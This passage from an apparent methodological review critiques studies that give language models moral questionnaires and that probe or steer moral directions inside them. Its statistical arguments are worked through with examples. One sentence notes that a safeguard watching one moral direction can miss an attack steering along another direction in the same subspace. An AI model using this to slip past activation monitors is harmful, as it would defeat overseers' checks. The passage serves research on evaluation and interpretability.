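In one demonstration, researchers gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times, keeping earlier answers in the conversation, and treated the runs as a population. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained about 6 per cent. The analysis excluded 18 other items because GPT-4 answered each the same way every time.

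This difference could arise even if the item worked equally well in both groups. The loadings are standardized, so they depend on how much the respondents differ in open-mindedness. With a variance of 1 among people, the item's answers have 0.36 units of variance from open-mindedness and 0.64 from error. Suppose that the runs of GPT-4 have the same error but only 12 per cent as much variance in open-mindedness. The explained share is then

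0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64) ≈ 0.06,

which gives a standardized loading of 0.25. The demonstration is therefore good evidence against treating runs as people, but weak evidence about what the item measures. Sühr and colleagues' other result is more persuasive. They also failed to find invariance when they assigned the model personas, which should produce more variation. Either way, researchers who want to interpret a model's score as a human trait have to supply the evidence for it.

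### What the answers of 50 models have in common

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, emotion and well-being, and summarized each model's answers to each questionnaire in one score. A single component, a weighted sum of the 45 scores, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models, and the next accounted for 12.0 per cent.

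Three psychology interns rated 300 of the items to help identify what the main component reflects. Models that scored high on the component tended to endorse statements about inner experience and to reject socially desirable ones. Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced their disagreement most on items closely tied to the component, which supports the part of this interpretation about inner experience. But the interns' ratings explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

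Answers cohere across models, but partly because of response tendencies that are not specific to the traits the questionnaires are named after. The method somewhat favours this conclusion because each questionnaire's score captures only the main way models differed on it, which can hide differences between subscales such as care and loyalty. To know whether 47.1 per cent is unusually high, we would need the same analysis of people who had answered all 45 questionnaires.

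A model's tendency to claim or deny inner experience could distort its moral scores. At least eight of the 36 MFQ-2 items describe feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs. Care, proportionality and purity have two each, loyalty and equality have one each, and authority has none. If a company trained a model to deny having feelings, the model might answer 1 instead of 5 on both of these care items. Its care score, the average of six items, would then fall by 8/6 ≈ 1.3 points and its authority score would not change, even if the model gave suffering as much weight as before.

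The closest evidence about moral structure comes from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), which had 21 models rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Models that judged loyalty violations harshly also tended to judge authority and sanctity violations harshly, as the theory predicts. But care was strongly correlated with sanctity and authority, and only weakly, if at all, with fairness. Kirgis suggests this is because companies train their models to avoid anything toxic. Some models may also rate every violation as more serious than others do, which would raise all the correlations. The sample of 21 models from six companies is too small to test these explanations.

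### The same questionnaire in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. The scores differed greatly between languages. These are the averages for GPT-3.5:

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4.99 | 3.14 | 4.77 | 4.40 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
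| Spanish | 3.90 | 2.11 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.74 |
| Difference | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 1.18 |

Aksoy interprets such differences as models adapting to the moral outlook of each language. But GPT-3.5 scored higher in Russian on all six foundations, by 1.52 points on average. A uniform shift of that size would account for about 93 per cent of the squared differences in the table, so the model may simply have used higher numbers in Russian. Only the remainder, such as the larger gaps for loyalty and authority, looks like a different moral profile.

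The conclusions also depend on what counts as one respondent. Aksoy compares four Western languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with four others (Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese). If the 400 runs in each group are treated as independent, the difference between the groups in GPT-3.5's loyalty scores is 12.4 times its standard error. If each language counts as one observation, the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, because Spanish scores far below the other three Western languages. Estimating the difference more precisely would require more languages rather than more runs.

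Aksoy also reports that all four models scored higher on purity in the Western languages, but GPT-4o-mini's scores for individual languages average lower in the Western languages (3.21) than in the others (3.47).

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models the older questionnaire in six languages and also found different profiles, including relatively high sanctity scores in Hindi. It uses these profiles as a supplementary check and bases its main analysis on the models' decisions. That is sensible when nobody has shown that the items work the same way in every language.

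### Simulated countries and estimates of real ones

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six open models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times each, and concluded that models "homogenize moral diversity". That conclusion fits some of the models much better than others. Mistral 7B's answers differed significantly between countries on only two of the 36 items, while Qwen 2.5 7B's differed on 34. Significant differences can be in the wrong direction, though, so they don't show that Qwen simulated the countries accurately.

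Münker also measured how far each model's answers were from people's. Some of the distances exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5, so they can't be average differences per item. If all the distances use the same formula, we can still compare them. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were 0.62 from Egyptian answers and 3.84 from Japanese ones. Mistral 7B's were 4.79 from Egyptian answers and 1.71 from Japanese ones, its smallest distance from any country. Japan's human averages are unusually low, so a model that always chooses low numbers will look better at simulating Japan than one that always chooses high numbers, regardless of what information either has about Japanese morality.

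A model's knowledge of other people's morals is easier to test, because the questions have right answers. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The researchers, whose full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each country would answer each item, and repeated every question ten times (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

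Zewail and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. They found the same underestimates when they used local languages with 4,666 new participants in nine countries, and a similar pattern with a questionnaire based on morality as cooperation. A general preference for high numbers can't explain errors in opposite directions. The survey participants answered online and may be more educated than other people in their countries, so some of the error may be in the human averages. Some may also come from purity items that work differently in different countries.

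The study is good evidence that these models misjudge what people in many countries value. It provides little evidence about what the models themselves favour, since someone can describe Egyptian attitudes to chastity accurately without sharing them.

### How models differ from each other and from people

Kirgis compared the models' ratings of the vignettes with those of a US sample. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were usually further from the human average.

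*AI Psychometrics* found the reverse in an earlier set of models, which put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. The two results come from different instruments as well as different models, so they don't show that models' values changed over time. Giving both instruments to both sets of models would separate the effect of the instrument from the effect of the model.

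Jung and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. They gave 17 models the MFQ-30 and asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to someone in authority. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice upheld each foundation. The correlations between scores and advice were negative or weakly positive, so a model with a high authority score was not clearly more likely to advise deference.

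The scores did relate to other questionnaires roughly as they do in people. For example, the authority score correlated 0.43 with a measure of benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. But with 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The agreement between questionnaires and the failure to predict advice are both measured too imprecisely to settle whether the questionnaire applies to language models. Anyone who uses the scores to predict conduct still needs to show that they can.

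### Answers that look like moral differences

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the tendency to agree with any statement has an effect of about 10 per cent in human surveys. Models may have the opposite tendency. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes".

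The MFQ-2 does not control for either tendency, because agreeing with any of its 36 items raises the score. If a change of language, prompt or activation raises every answer by half a point, all six scores rise by half a point.

A stronger tendency to agree raises scores less evenly near the top of the scale. Suppose a model answers 5, the maximum, to every care item and 3 to every purity item. If its tendency to agree rises by one point, care stays at 5 and purity rises to 4. The gap between them halves, and the model appears to have moved towards the binding foundations, although nothing specific to purity has changed.

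Reversed items can separate a model's tendency to agree from its concern for suffering. Suppose the concern alone would score 3.5 on a 1-to-5 scale and the tendency to agree adds 0.5 to every answer. The model answers 4.0 to "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain". A reversed item might be "Other people's emotional pain is their own business". The model would answer 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 to this item without the bias, but the bias raises the answer to 3.0, which is reverse-scored as 6 − 3.0 = 3.0. The two scores average 3.5, the correct value, and half their difference is 0.5, the bias. This works only if the two items measure the concern equally well.

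The order of the answer options matters too. Jung and colleagues found that most models often changed their answers when the options ran from "agree" to "disagree" rather than the reverse. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Yu and colleagues steered, was among the least consistent on all three questionnaires in the study, including the MFQ-30. Averaging over both orders removes the bias, but the average may contain no information about the model's moral views. A model that always picks the fourth of five options scores 4 in one order and 2 in the other, and its average of 3 looks like moderate concern.

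Models may also have memorized the questionnaire or discussions of it. Jung and colleagues reworded every item and compared how consistently the models and 150 people answered the two versions. Most models were within the human range, so their answers probably don't depend on having memorized the exact wording. They may still recognize the kind of question and, for example, give the answer that commentary on the theory associates with educated liberals.

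Refusals are easy to overlook because researchers handle them in different ways. Sühr and colleagues counted them as neutral answers, while Costa and colleagues dropped any persona for which a model would not answer every item. Aksoy's prompt banned words such as "cannot" and "however" and told the models not to write negative sentences about the subject, which may encourage agreement. Suppose a model gives two purity items a 1 and refuses the other four because they mention sex or the body. Counting the refusals as a neutral 3 gives a purity score of (2 + 12)/6 ≈ 2.3, while ignoring them gives 1.

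A similar cause may explain an odd result in Costa and colleagues' data. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, with no variation. The next-lowest care score among the 15 models was 3.50. The three identical scores seem more likely to reflect a fixed response, or a small number of answers that were kept, than a moral profile, but only the raw answers would show which.

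### How to give a model a human questionnaire

1. **State the unit of sampling.** A claim about one model needs many items and prompt wordings, a claim about models in general needs many unrelated models, and a claim about role-play needs many personas. Repeated runs show only how much the answers to one prompt vary.
2. **Reword the items.** Write several versions of each item and have people answer them as well, to check that the meaning stayed the same.
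3. **Add reversed items.** Write them without "not" where possible, since a model that misreads a negation will look as if it agrees with everything.
4. **Permute the options.** Use both orders of the scale equally often, and report how often the answer changes.
5. **Add non-moral control items.** The MFQ-30 includes two attention checks, as Andersen and Dichas note, but two items are too few to measure a response tendency. Better controls copy the form of the moral items. "It upsets me when a shop changes its layout" matches the items that begin "It upsets me", and "I think kitchens should have wooden worktops" matches those that begin "I think".
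6. **Record refusals separately.** Report them for each foundation, and calculate the score twice, with every refusal counted as 1 and then as 5. If the conclusion changes, there are too many refusals to support it.

Researchers should add more wordings of the questions before adding more runs of each wording. For example, if a care score has a standard deviation of 0.4 between wordings and 0.1 between runs of the same wording, 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.1²/100) ≈ 0.40. Ten runs of each of ten wordings use the same number of questions and give a standard error of √(0.4²/10 + 0.1²/100) ≈ 0.13.

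The same items can measure the effects of steering. A vector that increases concern for harm should raise agreement with the ordinary care items, lower agreement with the reversed ones, and leave the answers about shops and kitchens unchanged.

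## Testing whether moral directions have the predicted structure

Two models can give the same questionnaire answers through different internal processes. For this reason, researchers have also compared the moral directions inside a model to see whether they relate to one another as a moral theory predicts.

### Three hypotheses

A model might represent all of morality on a single good–bad axis, so that its "care" and "purity" directions are the same. It might have an unrelated direction for each moral concern. Or it might have distinct directions that lie in a shared subspace and have a common component.

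| Hypothesis | Cosine similarity between directions | A probe tested on another moral concept | Adding or removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single good–bad axis | Near 1 | About as accurate as on its own concept | Changes all moral judgments alike |
| Separate directions | Near 0 | No better than guessing | Changes only its own concept |
| Distinct directions in a shared subspace | Between 0 and 1 | Better than guessing, worse than on its own concept | Changes its own concept most and the others somewhat |

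To illustrate the shared-subspace hypothesis, suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length s, which is the same for every direction, and a specific part of length u. Suppose also that the specific parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then s²/(s² + u²). With s = 3 and u = 5, it is 9/34 ≈ 0.26, so about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared.

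Different hypotheses can hold for different kinds of direction. Some directions separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, while others separate texts about care from neutral texts. A model could have one direction for its moral verdicts and many for the moral topic of a text.

### Probes trained on the five parts of ETHICS

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, studied verdicts on the five parts of ETHICS in six models: Gemma-3-4B, three models of about 7 billion parameters (from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They turned each item into a question with answers (A) and (B), recorded the activation at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe for each part at every layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy reached about 95 per cent on virtue ethics and 84 per cent on utilitarianism.

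Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four parts, at the layer 65 per cent of the way through the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe had an accuracy of 0.67 on virtue ethics, but the commonsense probe had only 0.51 on justice, which is close to guessing. The probes' predictions had high confidence even when accuracy was poor. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model does not use a single good–bad axis, because a single axis would have made transfer uniform.

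They also tested whether a conflict between two probes predicts inconsistent answers. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes, and the confidence of each is c = 2|p − 0.5|, the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

With p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Xu and colleagues had three models answer each selected item ten times. The correlation between C and how much the answers varied ranged from 0.29 to 0.36. But they acknowledge that difficult items could cause both conflict and variation. Also, the output of a probe trained to tell which of two situations is more pleasant has no clear meaning when an item describes only one.

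Xu and colleagues report that the probes failed further checks run after the paper was submitted. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probe directions changed how often the model chose A over B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues accept that the probes may have learned how each dataset was constructed.

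The labels may be one reason for the steering result. In the utilitarianism items, the label is the position of the more pleasant situation, so the probe trained on them learned to predict whether the right answer was A or B. The probes read the activation at the last token, where a model is likely to represent the letter it is about to give. Steering along a direction for that letter would shift the model's choices without improving them. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing which letter means "acceptable" in every part.

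### Why uneven transfer can come from the dataset

Each part of ETHICS had its own question in the prompt, such as "Is this morally acceptable?" for commonsense and "Should this scenario occur?" for deontology. A probe trained on one part can therefore use cues that don't help with another.

Suppose a model has a single goodness coordinate and a second coordinate that tracks an irrelevant cue, such as length. Acceptable commonsense items have activation (1, 2) and unacceptable ones have (−1, −2), so the cue correlates with the label. Among justice items, the cue is unrelated to the label. Just items have activation (1, 1) or (1, −1), and unjust ones have (−1, 1) or (−1, −1).

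The difference in means gives the direction (1, 2) for commonsense. The just items have projections of 3 and −1 onto this direction and the unjust items have projections of 1 and −3, so a threshold of 0 sorts only half of them correctly. The justice direction, (1, 0), sorts every commonsense item correctly. Transfer is therefore perfect from justice to commonsense but no better than guessing from commonsense to justice, even though the model has only one moral axis.

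The labels also have different meanings. In virtue ethics, the correct answer is "yes" when a trait fits the behaviour, even if the trait is "rude". A good–bad axis would not predict that label, so poor transfer to virtue ethics is not evidence against such an axis. Deontology labels also depend on fit, in this case between an excuse and a duty, which may be why the deontology probe transferred comparatively well. Even the 0.67 may not be a success, because ETHICS pairs each behaviour with five traits, of which one fits. If the test items kept that ratio, always answering "no" would score 0.80.

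A fixed threshold can also hide successful transfer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* took probes trained on single sentences and tested them on short narrative dilemmas. In a model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy was only 61 per cent, but the same directions ranked the moral text above its matched neutral text in over 90 per cent of pairs. The directions transferred, and accuracy was low because the thresholds did not fit the new texts.

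A better design varies the factors independently. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) combined two ways of framing a question, by rules and by consequences, with two verdicts, permitted and prohibited. In three models, the framing direction was almost unrelated to the verdict, and the verdict direction was almost unrelated to the framing (correlations below 0.04). Steering along the framing direction corrected errors on rule-framed questions and left answers to consequence-framed ones unchanged. A single good–bad axis can't explain this, but a good–bad axis plus a direction for wording might. The framing direction did only modestly better than word-based classifiers on new phrasings.

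### Directions for six moral foundations

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* examines what texts are about. It covers three OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and six moral foundations, including liberty. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each with one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A probe trained on 32 of these pairs supplies the foundation's direction, which is tested on the other 8.

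The average cosine similarity of 0.26 fits the shared-subspace hypothesis, and all the pairwise similarities were positive. Before training, the average was only 0.06.

The near-zero similarity between the six non-moral concepts shows that the method does not make every set of six directions look alike. But those concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) are largely unrelated, while the moral foundations are six varieties of one thing. Six related concepts, such as six illnesses or six sports, would be a fairer comparison. Including sentiment also doesn't help show whether the foundations share something moral or only something emotional, because finding a shared emotional component requires several emotional concepts.

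Another test used dilemmas between two foundations, such as whether a nurse should break protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, 11.8 per cent of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its own two foundations, compared with 4.4 per cent for the planes of foundations not involved. The foundation directions therefore pick up something that recurs in new texts, but it could be subject matter, because stories about care and authority will often mention patients and rules.

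The most informative test compared directions from these sentences with directions from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, using the difference in means in the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same foundation, different datasets | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Different foundations, both from the study's sentences | 0.41 on average |
| Different foundations, both from the vignettes | 0.62 on average |

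The paper takes the positive values in the first row as evidence that the directions belong to the model and not to one dataset. These values are too large to be chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.03. But the directions for two different foundations are much more similar when measured with the same texts than the directions for one foundation measured with different texts. Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren show the same pattern.

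The table somewhat exaggerates the problem. Using only five vignettes per foundation makes the directions noisy, which lowers the values in the first row, and subtracting the same neutral texts for every foundation raises the values in the other two. Interpreting the 0.19 similarity between the care directions from the two datasets also requires the similarity between care from one dataset and loyalty from the other. If the two similarities were about equal, the 0.19 would reflect only what moral texts have in common, not anything specific to care.

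### How distinct directions can be interchangeable

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) tested both geometry and interventions for six moral systems in 13 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction within a shared low-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls an endorsement subspace. Yet substituting one system's direction for another's could still change the model's judgments, though this worked better for some targets than for others.

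Two moral directions can be distinguishable and still have the same effect on a model's verdict. For example, suppose the duty vector is (3, 4, 0) and the utilitarian vector is (3, 0, 4). Their cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, and a probe can tell them apart by the last two coordinates. But if the model's later layers compute the verdict from the first coordinate alone, adding either vector raises that coordinate by 3 and changes the verdict by the same amount.

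A small change to the example makes the substitution uneven. Suppose that on questions about duties, the later layers also add half of the second coordinate. The duty vector then raises the verdict by 3 + 2 = 5 and the utilitarian vector by 3, so the substitute has 60 per cent of the original effect. On other questions, the two vectors still have equal effects.

To test this explanation, a researcher can remove the shared component and steer with what is left. In the example, the remainder of the duty vector, (0, 4, 0), would have an effect only on questions about duties. The researcher should also try random directions from the shared subspace, because if those work as well, labelling the vectors by moral system doesn't help explain their effect. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* found that the component shared by Kantian and utilitarian vectors was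 at least six times as large as the framework-specific part at every layer.

A safeguard that monitors one moral direction can therefore miss an attack along another direction in the same subspace. The ICML paper also found that steering had about as much effect on which moral system a model emphasized as on what the model endorsed, so the specific parts do have some effect.

The shared component may not be moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tested 14 models on 227 pairs of short phrases that five people had checked. Some pairs differed morally, some differed by another standard such as prudence or etiquette, and some differed only in how good a thing or situation was. In every model, adding one direction shifted all three kinds of judgment alike.

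The study also identified ten attention heads in each model that affected moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing these ten reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The identified heads were about as important for non-moral norms. When the prompt left out the word "morally", they also contributed as much to phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was judged.

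The models could still tell the standards apart, but the distinction contributed little to their moral verdicts. When a prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models preferred the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing the direction that carried information about the kind of norm weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

### Testing vectors against a circle of values

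Moral Foundations Theory predicts only roughly how its foundations are related, but Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values makes a more precise prediction. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values such as caring and concern for equality close together and conflicting ones such as independence and conformity far apart. With 20 evenly spaced values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the predicted similarity between values k steps apart is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

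In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on vectors from seven steering methods. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral, and used 200 questions per value. Four methods derive vectors from the differences between the model's activations for the two answers. The other three adjust a vector to make the model favour the value-expressing answer.

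The table shows results for two base models, which have had no instruction tuning. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | Match with theory, Qwen3.5-9B (rank correlation) | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match with theory, Llama-3.1-8B (rank correlation) | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
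| Difference in sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Adjusted for the answer (OPT) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Adjusted for preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that a method can steer successfully through a shortcut that ignores how values are related. The Qwen results support this, since OPT gained nearly as much as the difference in means even though OPT had hardly any of the predicted structure. In Llama, OPT and BiPO were not comparably successful, gaining only about a third as much as the methods above them.

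The structure held in two checks. For the difference in means in Qwen, the correlation was 0.44 with new examples and 0.46 after a language model paraphrased every question and answer. Paraphrasing keeps the topic, though, so the second check does not rule out topic as an explanation for the correlation.

A bigger concern is that one argument can express several values. If neighbouring values often share arguments, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the examples had a single label. The correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. It also fell for the unsteered activations, so the change of sample may explain part of the drop. Using only single-label examples would make the test clearer.

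They also measured how steering towards one value changed the model's choices for the others. With the difference-based methods, compatible values rose and opposing ones fell, as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average response. If steering raised compatible values by 8 points and opposing ones by 2, with an average of 5, the adjusted effects would be +3 and −3, so the opposing values would seem to fall even though the model chose them more often.

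### Texts, methods and models as causes of disagreement

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their contrast sets. Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, which can reveal a good–bad axis. The six-foundation study compared moral and neutral texts, which mostly reveals what makes moral texts recognizable. Yu and colleagues also found distinct directions for the foundations and regard them as support for moral pluralism, but a model could have distinct directions for subject matter and still have a single axis for verdicts.

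The choice of neutral texts can affect which hypothesis a result seems to support. When the six-foundation study compared non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, the average similarity among those concepts was 0.53, twice that among the moral foundations.

The measured similarity between directions also depends on how they are extracted. In the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the foundation directions had an average similarity of 0.22 when extracted with probes and 0.41 with differences in means. Abootorabi and colleagues also subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them. This removes any component that the values share, so their test can't show whether one exists. The six-foundation study kept the shared component and based its conclusion on it.

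Differences between models are harder to judge. With the difference in means, the match with Schwartz's circle ranged from 0.13 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B, and instruction tuning reduced Qwen3.5-9B's match to 0.24. But Abootorabi and colleagues report two values for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in their comparison of models and 0.50 in their comparison of methods, so a gap of 0.13 between models could come from the set-up.

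The studies also had different results on whether the individualizing and binding foundations form two groups. Abootorabi and colleagues found that directions within a group were more similar than directions from different groups, by 0.04 to 0.10 for the difference-based methods. The six-foundation study, which used a different list of foundations, found no such grouping in any layer. Neither study had enough foundations to settle the question with a test that randomly reassigns them to groups. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. They can be split into a group of two and a group of four in 15 ways, which gives a lowest p-value of 0.07.

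The evidence so far best fits a largely shared axis for moral verdicts, which is also used for non-moral evaluation, and distinct directions for subject matter. The interventions support the shared axis better than the cosines do, because a small part of a vector can produce most of its effect.

### Checks a reader should demand

Researchers should test on paraphrased data first, because the ETHICS probes failed on it. They should apply the original probe to the paraphrases and report how often its prediction changes. Extracting new vectors from the paraphrases, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, shows only that the overall pattern is stable.

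A harder test is to compare directions from two datasets for the same construct. The care direction from the first dataset should be more similar to the second dataset's care direction than to its loyalty or purity direction. Both datasets should use matched neutral texts.

The valence control needs several kinds of pleasant and unpleasant events without moral content, such as good and bad weather, food, health and luck at cards. If the directions for these events have an average pairwise similarity of about 0.26, the similarity between moral foundations needs no moral explanation. If the moral directions are also close to the weather and food directions, the shared component is probably emotional.

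Researchers can shuffle the labels to see what results a method produces by chance. A linear probe with 2,049 parameters can almost always separate 64 training texts perfectly, however they are labelled, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative. With shuffled labels, that accuracy should fall to 50 per cent. To test for Schwartz's circle, researchers can shuffle the names of the 20 values thousands of times and count how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. Abootorabi and colleagues report p-values that assume the 190 pairs of values are independent, but each vector appears in 19 pairs, so the p-values overstate the certainty.

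Finally, researchers should compare the directions with the structure of the texts alone. They can embed the same texts with an ordinary text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and subtract the neutral texts' vectors in the same way. The unsteered activations in Abootorabi and colleagues' study are not an equivalent baseline because they don't include this subtraction.

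Suppose that the steering vectors' similarities correlate 0.46 with the theory and 0.70 with the embeddings', and that the embeddings' correlate 0.50 with the theory. The partial correlation between the vectors and the theory is then

(0.46 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.18.

Most of the match would then reflect which texts resemble each other. The model would still contain that structure, but finding it would provide little evidence about how the model makes moral judgments.

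## Testing what a moral foundation vector changes

Researchers have to add a direction to a running model to see what it changes, because comparing directions does not show this. Yu and colleagues' experiments are the fullest test of this kind for moral foundations, since they cover the process from writing the texts to measuring the effects of steering on three instruments. The current version of their study covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, made up of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

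### The vignettes and their raters

The vectors come from 1,325 vignettes, with 216 to 242 for each foundation and for social norms. About one in ten is an original Moral Foundations Vignette, and GPT-5-mini wrote the rest. For emotional harm, the prompt required 120 sentences spread over ten everyday settings and excluded physical harm, threats, family members and people in authority. Human experts then reviewed every new sentence.

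Yu and colleagues checked length and sentiment and concluded that the vectors probably do not share one negative tone. The data support this. On average, the loyalty vignettes are more positive than the social-norm vignettes (+0.21 against +0.01), and the authority vignettes are more negative (−0.19). Sentiment alone would separate loyalty from authority vignettes about 76 per cent of the time. However, the vignettes for every foundation, not only care, are longer than those for social norms, so all five vectors may partly reflect length. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a rule that used only length would tell loyalty vignettes from social-norm vignettes about 80 per cent of the time.

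To compare the new vignettes with the originals, 39 people, mostly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, each rated how wrong the acts in 30 vignettes were. On a scale from 1 to 5, the originals averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31. In an equivalence test, the difference fell within the 0.30-point margin that Yu and colleagues set (p = 0.033). That test treats 77 averages as independent, although nearly every participant contributed two of them. If the second average added no information, the standard error would rise from 0.085 to 0.12, and the data would no longer rule out a difference larger than the margin.

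Even if the two sets are equally serious, the ratings don't show that both concern the same foundation. Yu and colleagues describe the wrongness ratings as a measure of how well each vignette reflects its moral domain, but someone can find an act very wrong without thinking that it belongs under care. Raters of the original vignettes had to say which kind of violation each one was. Asking the same about the new vignettes would directly test whether they belong to their assigned foundations, which so far only the expert review addresses.

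### How well the vectors separate Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues next tested whether the vectors detect moral content in ordinary writing. They took Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation and scored each post by projecting its activation onto the vectors. They then measured the distance between the scores of posts with and without the matching label, and divided it by the standard deviation within the groups. If the two sets of scores have the same shape, the result is the number of standard deviations between their averages.

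In the base models, the standardized distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. The AUC, the probability that a random post with the label scores higher than a random post without it, was above 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If scores in both groups are normally distributed and the groups are equally large, the best possible cut-off sorts only 53 per cent of posts correctly at a distance of 0.16 and 64 per cent at 0.71. The AUC at a distance of 0.71 would be about 0.69.

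The lower figures also slightly overstate the separation, because the distance cannot be negative and Yu and colleagues report it at the layer where it is largest. Even at a single layer, two groups of 1,000 posts from the same distribution would show a distance of about 0.06 by chance. Still, Reddit posts are very different from one-sentence vignettes and were not used to build the vectors, so any consistent separation is evidence that the vectors capture something more general than the style of the vignettes.

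Vectors that compare one foundation directly with another separated some pairs less well. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the distance was 0.07, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. In 12 of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. Yu and colleagues say in their main text that the foundations form "highly separable linear axes". In their appendix, they more cautiously describe care and sanctity as fairly isolated and the other three as a group, which fits these results better.

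Separation is also a poor predictor of steering, so the effect of steering needs its own evidence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered the model.

### A rise at the best layer

For the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues applied each vector at seven strengths, including zero, and fitted a straight line to the score on the matching MFQ-2 subscale. They did this at many layers and kept the layer with the steepest upward slope, provided the line fitted well (R² of at least 0.9). At least one layer passed in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The exceptions were care and authority in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

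The result shows that the vectors can raise the scores they are named after, and in nearly every model. It is less surprising than it sounds, though, because a good linear fit is what we should expect from any small change to an activation. The score is a smooth function of the activation h, so for small α

score(h + αv) ≈ score(h) + α(g·v),

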